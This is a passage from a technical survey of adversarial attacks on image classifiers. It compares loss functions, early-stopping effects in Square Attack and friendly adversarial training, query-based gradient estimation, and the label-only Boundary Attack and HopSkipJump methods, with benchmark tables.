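| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

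MIFPE beat the other three losses on every network tested except Atzmon and colleagues', where it did no better than the margin loss. Compared with cross-entropy, it lowered robust accuracy by 39 points on that network and by 0.9 to 7.6 points on the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget.

Yu and Xu attribute the gains to reducing rounding errors, including those too small to turn the gradient into zero. This explanation is convincing for Atzmon and colleagues' network but less so for the others. When Yu and Xu ran ordinary PGD on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, the measured robust accuracy hardly changed, although double precision should have helped if rounding were the main problem there.

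Rescaling the logits also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes. If the true class has a logit of 12 and two wrong classes have 2 and 1, rescaling lowers the leading wrong class's share of the weight from 73% to 52%. Near the decision boundary, with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, rescaling raises that share from 71% to 99.99%. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight widely at first and concentrates it on one wrong class near the boundary, much like a run that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss. This could account for a good part of MIFPE's advantage.

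It would also explain the result for hypersphere embedding. The gaps between that network's two largest logits are all below 1, so nothing rounds to zero. But if all its logits are close together, cross-entropy gives nearly equal weight to every wrong class, even near the boundary.

Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM (for sequential difference maximisation), works in stages. It first minimises the probability of the true class. Later stages maximise the gap between the leading wrong class and the true class, p_j − p_y, while pushing down the other classes one at a time. As long as the network is still correct, the loss in stage n is essentially

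(p_j − p_y) / (p_j − p₍ₙ₎),

where p₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability. The numerator is negative, so a larger denominator brings the ratio closer to zero. The attack can therefore raise this loss by closing the gap or by lowering p₍ₙ₎, which leaves more probability for the leading rival.

The table gives average robust accuracies for ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Every attack except AutoAttack had 500 steps.

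| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.7% | 27.7% |
| Auto-PGD | 49.9% | 27.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner within the budget | 47.5% | 24.2% |
| SDM | 45.7% | 22.6% |
| AutoAttack | 45.4% | 22.5% |

SDM improves on PGD by about five points on both datasets, but improves on the Carlini-Wagner attack by less than two. It comes within 0.3 points of AutoAttack using 15% to 20% of the computation. On the images where SDM fooled the model and PGD did not, the average cross-entropy was 1.03 for SDM and 1.19 for PGD.

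Like GAMA, SDM uses probabilities, so its gradient should also round to zero on a network with very large logits. Liu and colleagues report no test on a network known to have this problem.

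## Stopping at the first misclassification: Square Attack and early-stopped PGD

An attack that stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input can end at a low loss even if its objective and search method are good. Square Attack stops early to save queries, and early-stopped PGD does so to make milder examples for adversarial training.

### Where a stopping attack ends

Suppose an attack checks the model's answer after every update and stops at the first misclassification. The margin m is zero or negative before the last update and positive after it. The final margin is therefore the overshoot, which is how far the last update pushed m past zero, the decision boundary. The overshoot can't be larger than the total increase in m from that update.

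The table shows an invented five-step run on a two-class model.

| Step | Margin | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −6 | 0.002 | correct |
| 1 | −2 | 0.13 | correct |
| 2 | 1 | 1.31 | wrong |
| 3 | 5 | 5.01 | wrong |
| 4 | 9 | 9.00 | wrong |
| 5 | 12 | 12.00 | wrong |

The attack returns the image from step 2, with a loss of 1.31, if it stops on success, and the image from step 5, with a loss of 12.00, if it doesn't. Either result counts as one success. Step 2 raised the margin by 3, but the first 2 units only brought the image to the boundary. If the image had started that step exactly on the boundary, the loss would still have been only 3.05.

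A PGD step of size α raises the margin by at most about α‖∇m‖₁, so halving α roughly halves the largest possible overshoot. Shorter steps often make a search more accurate, but when the attack stops at the first misclassification, they also tend to lower its final loss.

An attack that stops at the first misclassification fools at least as many images as the full run, because the two take identical steps until that point. It may even fool more, since a full run that returns only its last point can drift back to a correct answer. Stopping has no effect on images that the attack never fools, so the whole reduction in loss comes from the images it does fool. On an undefended network, that is usually nearly all of them.

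In *PGD-Imp*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested stopping on success on its own while looking for adversarial changes that people can't see. They attacked an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of two brightness levels out of 255. PGD with 100 steps fooled the network on every image, with an average ℓ2 distance of 2.44. When PGD stopped on success, it still fooled the network every time, but the average distance fell to 1.60 and the average number of steps to 9.9. Li and colleagues did not report the loss, but a shorter distance at the same success rate is consistent with examples close to the boundary. Also spreading the budget over smaller, gradually growing steps reduced the distance to 0.86. They had to check for success on the rounded image, because saving an image in whole brightness levels can undo a change that only just crosses the boundary.

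Whether PGD stops early depends on the implementation. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, do not check for success during a run. Since successful PGD attacks usually need only a few steps, a successful 100-step run in these libraries would spend most of its time pushing an already misclassified image further past the decision boundary.

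### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed an attack that needs only the model's scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that raise the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square, whose size follows a fixed schedule.
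3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and add 2ε with that sign to the perturbation throughout the square. Then clip the perturbation back into the box.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if its margin is higher than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
5. Stop if the model misclassifies the image or the queries have run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Because step 3 uses 2ε, the result doesn't depend on the previous perturbation. If the sign is positive, a perturbation of −ε becomes +ε, and one of +ε becomes 3ε, which is clipped back to +ε. Each colour channel is therefore shifted by the same amount throughout the square, either +ε or −ε. Except in pixels near the limits of the valid range, every value is always shifted by the full ε.

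The squares shrink during the attack, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the area of the square eight times, after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 5% of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

Square Attack uses squares because image networks usually begin with small square filters, which respond to a few neighbouring pixels at a time. A changed region affects a filter most strongly if it covers the filter's whole window. Among regions with a given number of pixels, a square contains the most whole windows. For example, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows of size 3 × 3, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none.

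Changing square regions took far fewer queries than changing scattered pixels. On an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet with ε = 0.05, scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour channel took 73. Replacing the striped start with random noise raised the last figure to 91. All these versions fooled the network on every image.

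Andriushchenko and colleagues stop the attack at the first misclassification to use as few queries as possible. Without this rule, the attack would use all 10,000 queries on every image instead of an average of 73. Using fewer queries saves money for an attacker who pays for access. In 2018, one commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond an initial allowance, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

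Square Attack's examples therefore have an unusual combination of a full-sized perturbation and a low loss. The attack uses almost all of ε from its first query, so its examples can be as far from the original image as PGD's. But most perturbations of that size have a much lower loss than the best one, and the attack accepts the first that fools the model. Its objective does not favour a small margin. Without the check for success, the attack would continue to accept only improvements, so its margin could rise further but never fall.

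The overshoot can still be large when the attack succeeds on its first query. On an undefended VGG network, the median number of queries for a successful attack was one, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successfully attacked images. For these images, the "last update" is the whole perturbation, and the stripes alone determine the final margin.

Square Attack is also one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a 2026 paper, describes accuracy under AutoAttack as the main metric in robustness benchmarks. Stopping early does not affect this accuracy.

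### Estimating a gradient from queries

Other score-based attacks use queries to estimate the gradient and then follow it as a white-box attack would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope for one pixel value at a time. They raise the value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h),

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all the others. This takes two queries per value. An input to Inception-v3, a common ImageNet network, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds each, that is about three hours. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

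To avoid this cost, ZOO updates a small batch of pixel values at a time and prioritizes the more important ones. It uses its estimates in a Carlini-Wagner attack, so its final loss depends on both the confidence parameter κ and the accuracy of those estimates.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which measures slopes along random directions instead of single pixel values. For n random directions u₁ to uₙ and a small distance σ, the estimate of the gradient of a score F is

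ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of ĝ. With a limit of L queries and N queries per estimate, the attack can take L/N steps, so using more queries to improve each direction leaves fewer steps. On Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, the attack made the network predict a randomly selected wrong class for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. Like Square Attack, it stopped once it succeeded.

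In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient. If an attacker measures the slope along k independent random directions out of d, the measurements capture on average a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(k/d) when k is much smaller than d. With 50 directions, this is 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.014 for an Inception-v3 input. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 on the larger input would take about 67,000 directions. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension.

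An attack can nonetheless succeed with a poor estimate. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, ran FGSM on ImageNet with a deliberately damaged gradient. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% were correct in total. The network still misclassified more than 60% of the images at ε = 0.05. By the tangent-plane formula, the expected gain in loss is only a fifth of what FGSM would get from the correct signs:

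0.6 × ε‖g‖₁ − 0.4 × ε‖g‖₁ = 0.2 × ε‖g‖₁.

On an undefended network, a fifth of the gain is often enough to change the label. A poor direction can therefore reduce the loss far more than it reduces the success rate.

They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, the attacker does know something, because gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Their attack, Bandits, uses both facts. It failed on 4.6% of images within 10,000 queries on Inception-v3, compared with 22.2% for NES.

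Square Attack does not estimate a gradient. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, compared it with three attacks that do, including ZO-signSGD, which follows the signs of an estimated gradient. The networks were undefended, and each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image at ε = 0.05.

| Attack | Failures, Inception-v3 | Average queries | Failures, ResNet-50 | Average queries |
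|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2% | 1,763 | 8.7% | 1,335 |
| ZO-signSGD | 10.6% | 927 | 7.8% | 887 |
| Bandits | 8.4% | 1,339 | 3.4% | 854 |
| Square Attack | 0.5% | 217 | 0.0% | 78 |

The exact failure rates depend on the implementation. For Bandits on Inception-v3, Wang reports 8.4%, while Andriushchenko and colleagues report 3.4%. But Square Attack comes first in both comparisons, with far fewer queries.

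### What stopping costs and what the missing gradient costs

Square Attack is at a disadvantage to PGD because it stops at the first misclassification and doesn't use gradients. Only the lack of gradients can reduce the number of images it fools, so robust accuracy reflects the weaker search but not the early stopping.

Croce and Hein ran Square Attack and Auto-PGD separately on the same defended networks. Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy for 100 iterations, and Square Attack had 5,000 queries. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry et al., robust accuracy was 44.75% under Auto-PGD and 53.10% under Square Attack. The table adds networks by Carmon et al., Rice et al. and Engstrom et al. The last column divides the number of images Square Attack fooled by the number Auto-PGD fooled, excluding images the network misclassified before any attack.

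| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Ratio of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 80% |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 66.63% | 83% |
| Rice, CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.83% | 20.57% | 23.57% | 91% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 46.8% | 51% |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.62% | 80.92% | 47% |
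| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 31.5% | 46.6% | 37% |

On the network by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack fooled four images for every five that Auto-PGD fooled, even though it evaluated the network 50 times as often and optimised the margin directly. Under each norm, this ratio is lowest on ImageNet, whose images have far more pixel values. That is consistent with random search getting harder as the dimension grows, although the budgets and networks also differ. On another CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 2.06% under Auto-PGD and 71.43% under Square Attack. However, Square Attack is stronger than Auto-PGD on some networks with masked gradients.

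These accuracies do not measure how high the loss was. Suppose PGD and Square Attack each attack a two-class model on ten images. PGD fools the model on eight and would reach a margin of 12 on each of those if it ran to the end. Square Attack fools the model on six and would reach a margin of 7. If both attacks stop at the first misclassification, they end at a margin of 1 on the images they fool and −1 on the others.

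| Attack | Images fooled | Mean loss, full run | Mean loss, stop on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 of 10 | 9.66 | 1.11 |
| Square Attack | 6 of 10 | 4.33 | 0.91 |

Stopping at the first misclassification greatly lowers the loss of both attacks without changing the number of images they fool. Square Attack's lack of a gradient lowers both its loss and its number of successes. Stopping also hides most of the difference in search quality, since it shrinks the gap in mean loss from 5.33 to 0.20. Measuring how much the missing gradient lowers Square Attack's loss would require switching off its success check and comparing it with a PGD run that also continues to the end.

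FGSM has only one step, so it never stops early. If that step takes an image from a margin of −6 to a margin of 4, the two-class loss is 4.02, about three times the stopping attack's loss of 1.31 in the first table. Where FGSM succeeds, it can reach a higher loss than a PGD attack that stops on success, even though PGD usually fools more images. Either attack could have the higher average loss over all images, depending on how often FGSM fails.

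### Early-stopped PGD

Early-stopped PGD has full access to the gradients but is designed to stop well short of the loss it could reach. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses it to generate training examples and calls the resulting method friendly adversarial training.

Their algorithm, PGD-K-τ, takes at most K ordinary PGD steps. Before each step, it checks the network's prediction. If the prediction is correct, it takes the step. If the prediction is wrong and τ is above zero, it takes the step and lowers τ by one. If the prediction is wrong and τ is zero, it stops.

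The parameter τ is thus the number of extra steps the attack may take after it succeeds. If the network stays wrong once it has erred, the attack ends at step

min(t₁ + τ, K),

where t₁ is the step of the first misclassification, a form that *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) also uses. In the invented run at the start of this section, t₁ is 2 and K is 5.

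| τ | Last step | Final margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9.00 |
| 3 or more | 5 | 12 | 12.00 |

Setting τ to K gives ordinary PGD. If the attack never fools the network, τ has no effect, and training uses the example from the full K steps. Friendly adversarial training therefore trains on low-loss examples for images where the attack succeeds and on the highest-loss examples PGD can find for the rest.

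The algorithm's formal goal is to find the lowest-loss example that the network misclassifies with at least a chosen confidence ρ. Zhang and colleagues define this confidence as the loss for the true class minus the lowest loss for any class. With cross-entropy, this difference equals the margin m on a misclassified image. So ρ works much like κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that the attacker minimises the loss instead of the distance.

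They use τ times the step size to approximate ρ. This can only be a rough approximation, because the step size is a change in pixel values and ρ is a difference between logits. For example, two extra steps might add 8 to the margin of one image and 1 to that of another.

*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) controls the loss more directly. Its attack stops when cross-entropy reaches a chosen threshold, and enlarges the perturbation budget if the current one is too small to reach it. For ten classes, a threshold above ln 10, or about 2.30, guarantees a misclassification. A threshold of 5 would end the invented run at step 3. The final loss is the threshold plus the overshoot, and the size of the perturbation varies from image to image.

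### Why train on low-loss examples?

Zhang and colleagues argue for training on weaker examples, even though adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst-case loss, because the highest-loss examples can make training too hard. PGD may push an image of one class so far past the boundary that it lands among ordinary images of another class, an effect they call cross-over mixture. The network then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents in much the same way.

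To look for it, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The two classes were clearly separate for clean images but heavily mixed for examples from 20 full PGD steps. The classes mixed much less when the same attack stopped at the first misclassification (τ = 0). This shows that early stopping keeps the classes more separate inside the network, but not that mixing lowers accuracy.

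Early stopping also makes the training examples stronger as the network improves, without a preset schedule. At first the network is easy to fool, so the attack needs few steps. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps. The attack also computes fewer gradients than a full PGD run, which saves training time.

In tests on a small network and a ResNet-18, raising τ steadily lowered accuracy on clean images. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3.

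They then trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, tested it at ε = 8/255, and compared the results with published figures for standard PGD training.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 65.94% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

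With the same training budget as standard training, friendly training was two points more accurate on clean images and no less accurate under PGD. With a training budget of 16/255, it kept almost the same clean accuracy as standard training and was four points more accurate under PGD. Standard training on a ResNet-18 basically failed at budgets above about 0.06 (15/255), while friendly training still worked. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on clean images.

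There are two reasons for caution. First, at ε = 8/255, the gain shrank from 9.4 points under FGSM to 0.3 under 20-step PGD, so an even stronger attack might have turned it into a loss. Second, the figures for standard training match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and later work got much better results from the same basic method, partly by changing ordinary training settings.

### How later tests judged the method

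Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slight change in weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. They therefore retrained a ResNet-18 with standard PGD training and with early-stopped PGD, using the same training settings for both. In the early-stopped runs, τ rose by one at each of two epochs, or passes through the data.

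| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| τ raised at passes 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| τ raised at passes 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| τ raised at passes 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under PGD by less than one, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points. A developer who tested only with PGD would have seen a large gain in clean accuracy and almost no loss of robustness. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize earlier claims that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. They point out that those claims relied on PGD and that stronger attacks can defeat the networks.

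MMA training, which also stops at misclassification, shows a similar pattern. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network as 50.12% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but 41.44% under the full AutoAttack. For the network by Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 44.75% and 44.04%. MMA training differs from standard PGD training in other ways, so early stopping may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

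The gain in clean accuracy in Pang and colleagues' experiment may justify losing two points of robustness if a developer cares mostly about ordinary inputs. The effect of τ in Zhang and colleagues' own tests suggests the same trade-off. A weaker training attack leaves the network more accurate on clean images but less robust to strong attacks.

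## Attacks that see only the label: Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Square Attack uses the model's scores, but a decision-based attack, often called a hard-label attack, has only the predicted label. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump therefore search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification instead of maximizing the loss.

### Turning labels into distances

Let φ(x′) be 1 if the model misclassifies x′ and −1 if it does not. The slope of φ is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where φ jumps, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Square Attack's rule of keeping only improvements would not work either, because φ improves only once, when the label flips.

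An attacker can still measure distance using only labels. Suppose the model classifies one image correctly and another incorrectly. The attacker queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends still get different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a boundary crossing to within 1/1,024 of the original distance between the images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, start from the same problem as PGD, maximising the loss within a budget. They then replace the loss with the distance to the boundary along a direction v:

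g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + r·v.

If g is below ε in some direction, the budget contains an adversarial example. The replacement therefore still tests whether an attacker can fool the model, but it no longer measures how high the loss can go.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues start Boundary Attack from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original. If any wrong class will do (an untargeted attack), the starting image is random noise. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class (a targeted attack), it is an ordinary image of that class. Each iteration works as follows:

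1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise, then project the result so that its distance from the original is the same as before. Query the model.
3. If the model is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the model is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps should leave the image adversarial. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably within the length of a step, so the attack shortens the step. It lengthens the step if about half or more do. It adjusts the step towards the original image in a similar way, and has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

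This search is slow because a random step of length s in an image with d pixel values typically moves only about s/√d in any one useful direction. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is 388. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes.

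But Boundary Attack finds very small changes when given enough queries. Brendel and colleagues reported median squared ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on five undefended networks. The table shows the unsquared distances divided by the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance on the same network.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.37 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 2.13 | 3.57 |
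| DeepFool | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack on four of the five networks, although DeepFool found even smaller ones on the three ImageNet networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran with its default settings, so a longer search might have matched Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks on three networks, Boundary Attack's distances were 5% to 32% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

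These results don't show which attack reaches the highest loss. Even FGSM, which normally uses the whole budget, was run at the smallest ε that fooled the model, so all four attacks were set up to finish close to the boundary.

Boundary Attack also works on networks with defensive distillation, because distillation scales up the logits without changing the label. On two distilled networks where FGSM failed, Boundary Attack succeeded with median distances 8% and 52% larger than on the undistilled versions.

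### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, kept Boundary Attack's objective but made better use of the queries. Boundary Attack discards a random step that leads back to a correct answer. HopSkipJump uses such steps to work out which way the boundary faces. For ℓ2 distances, iteration t works as follows:

1. Run a binary search along the line from the current misclassified image to the original, ending just on the wrong side of the boundary.
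2. Query many random points close to this boundary point. Use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Step along the estimated normal by the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the model is right at the new point, halve the step until it is wrong.
4. Return to step 1.

The attack always finishes with another binary search.

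A made-up two-class model with two inputs, a and b, shows how this shortens the distance. The original image is at (0, 0) and the margin is a − 3, so the boundary is the line a = 3 and the nearest point on it is 3 away. Suppose the first search ends at (3, 4) and every estimate of the normal is exact.

| Iteration | Boundary point | Distance | Loss there | Point after the step | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
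| 1 | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.69 | (8, 4) | 5.01 |
| 2 | (3, 1.50) | 3.35 | 0.69 | (5.37, 1.50) | 2.46 |
| 3 | (3, 0.84) | 3.11 | 0.69 | (4.80, 0.84) | 1.95 |
| Final search | (3, 0.52) | 3.05 | 0.69 | – | – |

Each step past the boundary changes the angle of the line back to the original input, so the next search crosses the boundary closer to that input. The attack reaches a loss of 5.01 in its first iteration, but it uses the point it finds there only to find a better line.

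Binary search to the boundary and gradient estimation at boundary points are both older than adversarial examples. *SurFree* (2021) traces them to research from 1997 onwards on watermarked images, and describes HopSkipJump as very similar to a method from that research, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

### Estimating the normal from labels

HopSkipJump draws B random unit vectors u₁ to u_B and queries the points at a small distance h from the boundary point x_t in those directions. If φ_b is the answer for x_t + h·u_b, and φ̄ is the average of all B answers, the estimate is

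v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b.

When the answers are evenly split between right and wrong, φ̄ is zero, so the sum adds the directions in which the model is wrong and subtracts those in which it is right. The parts parallel to the boundary tend to cancel out, while the parts along its normal accumulate. At the boundary, the normal points the same way as the gradient of the margin m, so the attacker is using only labels to estimate a direction that a white-box attack could compute directly.

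Chen and colleagues identify three sources of error.

One is curvature. If the probes are too far from x_t, the boundary bends between them. Let S be the leading wrong class's probability minus the true class's, and let L limit how fast its gradient changes. The cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is then at least

1 − 9L²h²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

so halving h cuts the possible shortfall to a quarter.

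Binary search also never lands exactly on the boundary, so the attacker can't make h as small as they like. A random probe moves only about h/√d perpendicular to the boundary. If x_t is much further than that from the boundary, nearly every probe gets the same answer and the attacker learns almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore set h to the distance between x_t and the original image, divided by d, and continue each search until the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line. On CIFAR-10 this fraction is about 1/170,000, and reaching it takes 18 queries. Subtracting φ̄, the average answer, reduces the error when one answer is more common than the other.

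The last source is the limited number of probes. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated how accurate an estimate can be when the attacker learns only the sign of the slope along q random directions at right angles to each other. The average squared cosine with the true gradient is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d.

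An attacker who measures the exact slopes gets a squared cosine of q/d. Seeing only signs lowers the squared cosine by about 36%, which the attacker can make up with about 1.6 times as many probes. HopSkipJump's random probes are nearly at right angles because the space has so many dimensions. With its initial 100 probes, the cosine should be about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. Most of this inaccuracy comes from the number of dimensions, which also limits attackers who see scores.

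The number of probes grows with √t, so later estimates are more accurate but use more queries. On ImageNet, 10,000 queries are enough for about 26 iterations.

### The loss at the boundary

Cross-entropy at m = 0 lies between ln 2 and ln K, by the bounds that link loss and margin. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, and the upper limit rises to 4.61 for 100 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. Extra queries bring the adversarial example closer to the original input but do not change this range. The final binary search ends so close to the boundary that the overshoot normally adds almost nothing to the loss.

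Access to gradients would not change the range either. Chen and colleagues first analysed a version of the algorithm that uses the true gradient, and it also returns to m = 0 after every step. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) built a white-box version to save time, because they needed 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 handwritten digits. They chose HopSkipJump partly because its examples lie very close to the boundary.

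A stricter definition of success would raise the loss. Brendel and colleagues point out that Boundary Attack can use any yes-or-no test of success, including whether the true class is missing from the model's top k classes. If k is 5, at least five classes must be at least as probable as the true one, so its probability is at most 1/6 and the loss is at least ln 6, or 1.79. But the attacker needs to see five labels per query instead of one.

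An attack that stops at the boundary, at a distance r smaller than the budget ε, leaves ε − r unused, whereas PGD would use it to raise the loss. On an undefended ResNet for CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.023 after 1,000 queries and 0.005 after 20,000. At ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the unused share of the budget grows from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

### Pushing past the boundary

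An attacker could use the rest of the budget by multiplying HopSkipJump's final perturbation by ε/r. This moves the input further along the same line, past the boundary, to the edge of the budget. The table shows the effect on the two-input model with an ℓ2 budget of 6.

| Result | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump after three iterations | 3.05 | 0.69 |
| Perfect minimum-norm attack | 3.00 | 0.69 |
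| HopSkipJump's perturbation, scaled up to the budget | 6.00 | 2.96 |
| Perfect fixed-budget attack | 6.00 | 3.05 |

Scaling recovers nearly all the missing loss without using scores or gradients, so the low loss in the first row comes almost entirely from the objective.

The margin of a real network does not rise linearly, so the gain is less certain. *GeoDA*, a decision-based attack from 2020, relies on the boundary having low average curvature near ordinary images, which suggests that the normal remains a good direction over short distances. But a flat boundary does not guarantee that the margin keeps rising beyond it. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the boundaries of modern networks also have narrow, sharply curved regions. A long push could pass through such a region and end where the model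 classifies the image correctly again.

With one more query, the attacker would catch that mistake but would not learn whether a push that stayed on the wrong side had raised or lowered the model's confidence. The attacker therefore could not choose between two such pushes or tell where to stop.

An attacker can build a proxy for the model's confidence from labels alone. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did this in a label-only version of their attack, which runs PGD on the proxy. For example, the attacker can add random noise to an image many times and count how often the model is wrong. The share of wrong answers tends to rise as the image moves further past the decision boundary. However, with 100 noisy copies, the standard error of that share can be as high as five percentage points, and the share stops rising once the model gets every copy wrong.

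Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that extending a perturbation to the full ε would raise the loss. They studied RayS, an attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of signs. It flips the signs in one block of pixels at a time and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. They proved that the pattern approaches the sign of the loss gradient, which is FGSM's direction, provided that the errors in choosing blocks stay small. Extending such a perturbation to the full ε should therefore give roughly FGSM's loss. However, their own attack, DPAttack, stops as soon as the boundary distance is at most ε and returns the image at that distance.

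### Distances and success rates

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack on undefended ResNets. The figures are median ℓ2 distances.

| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
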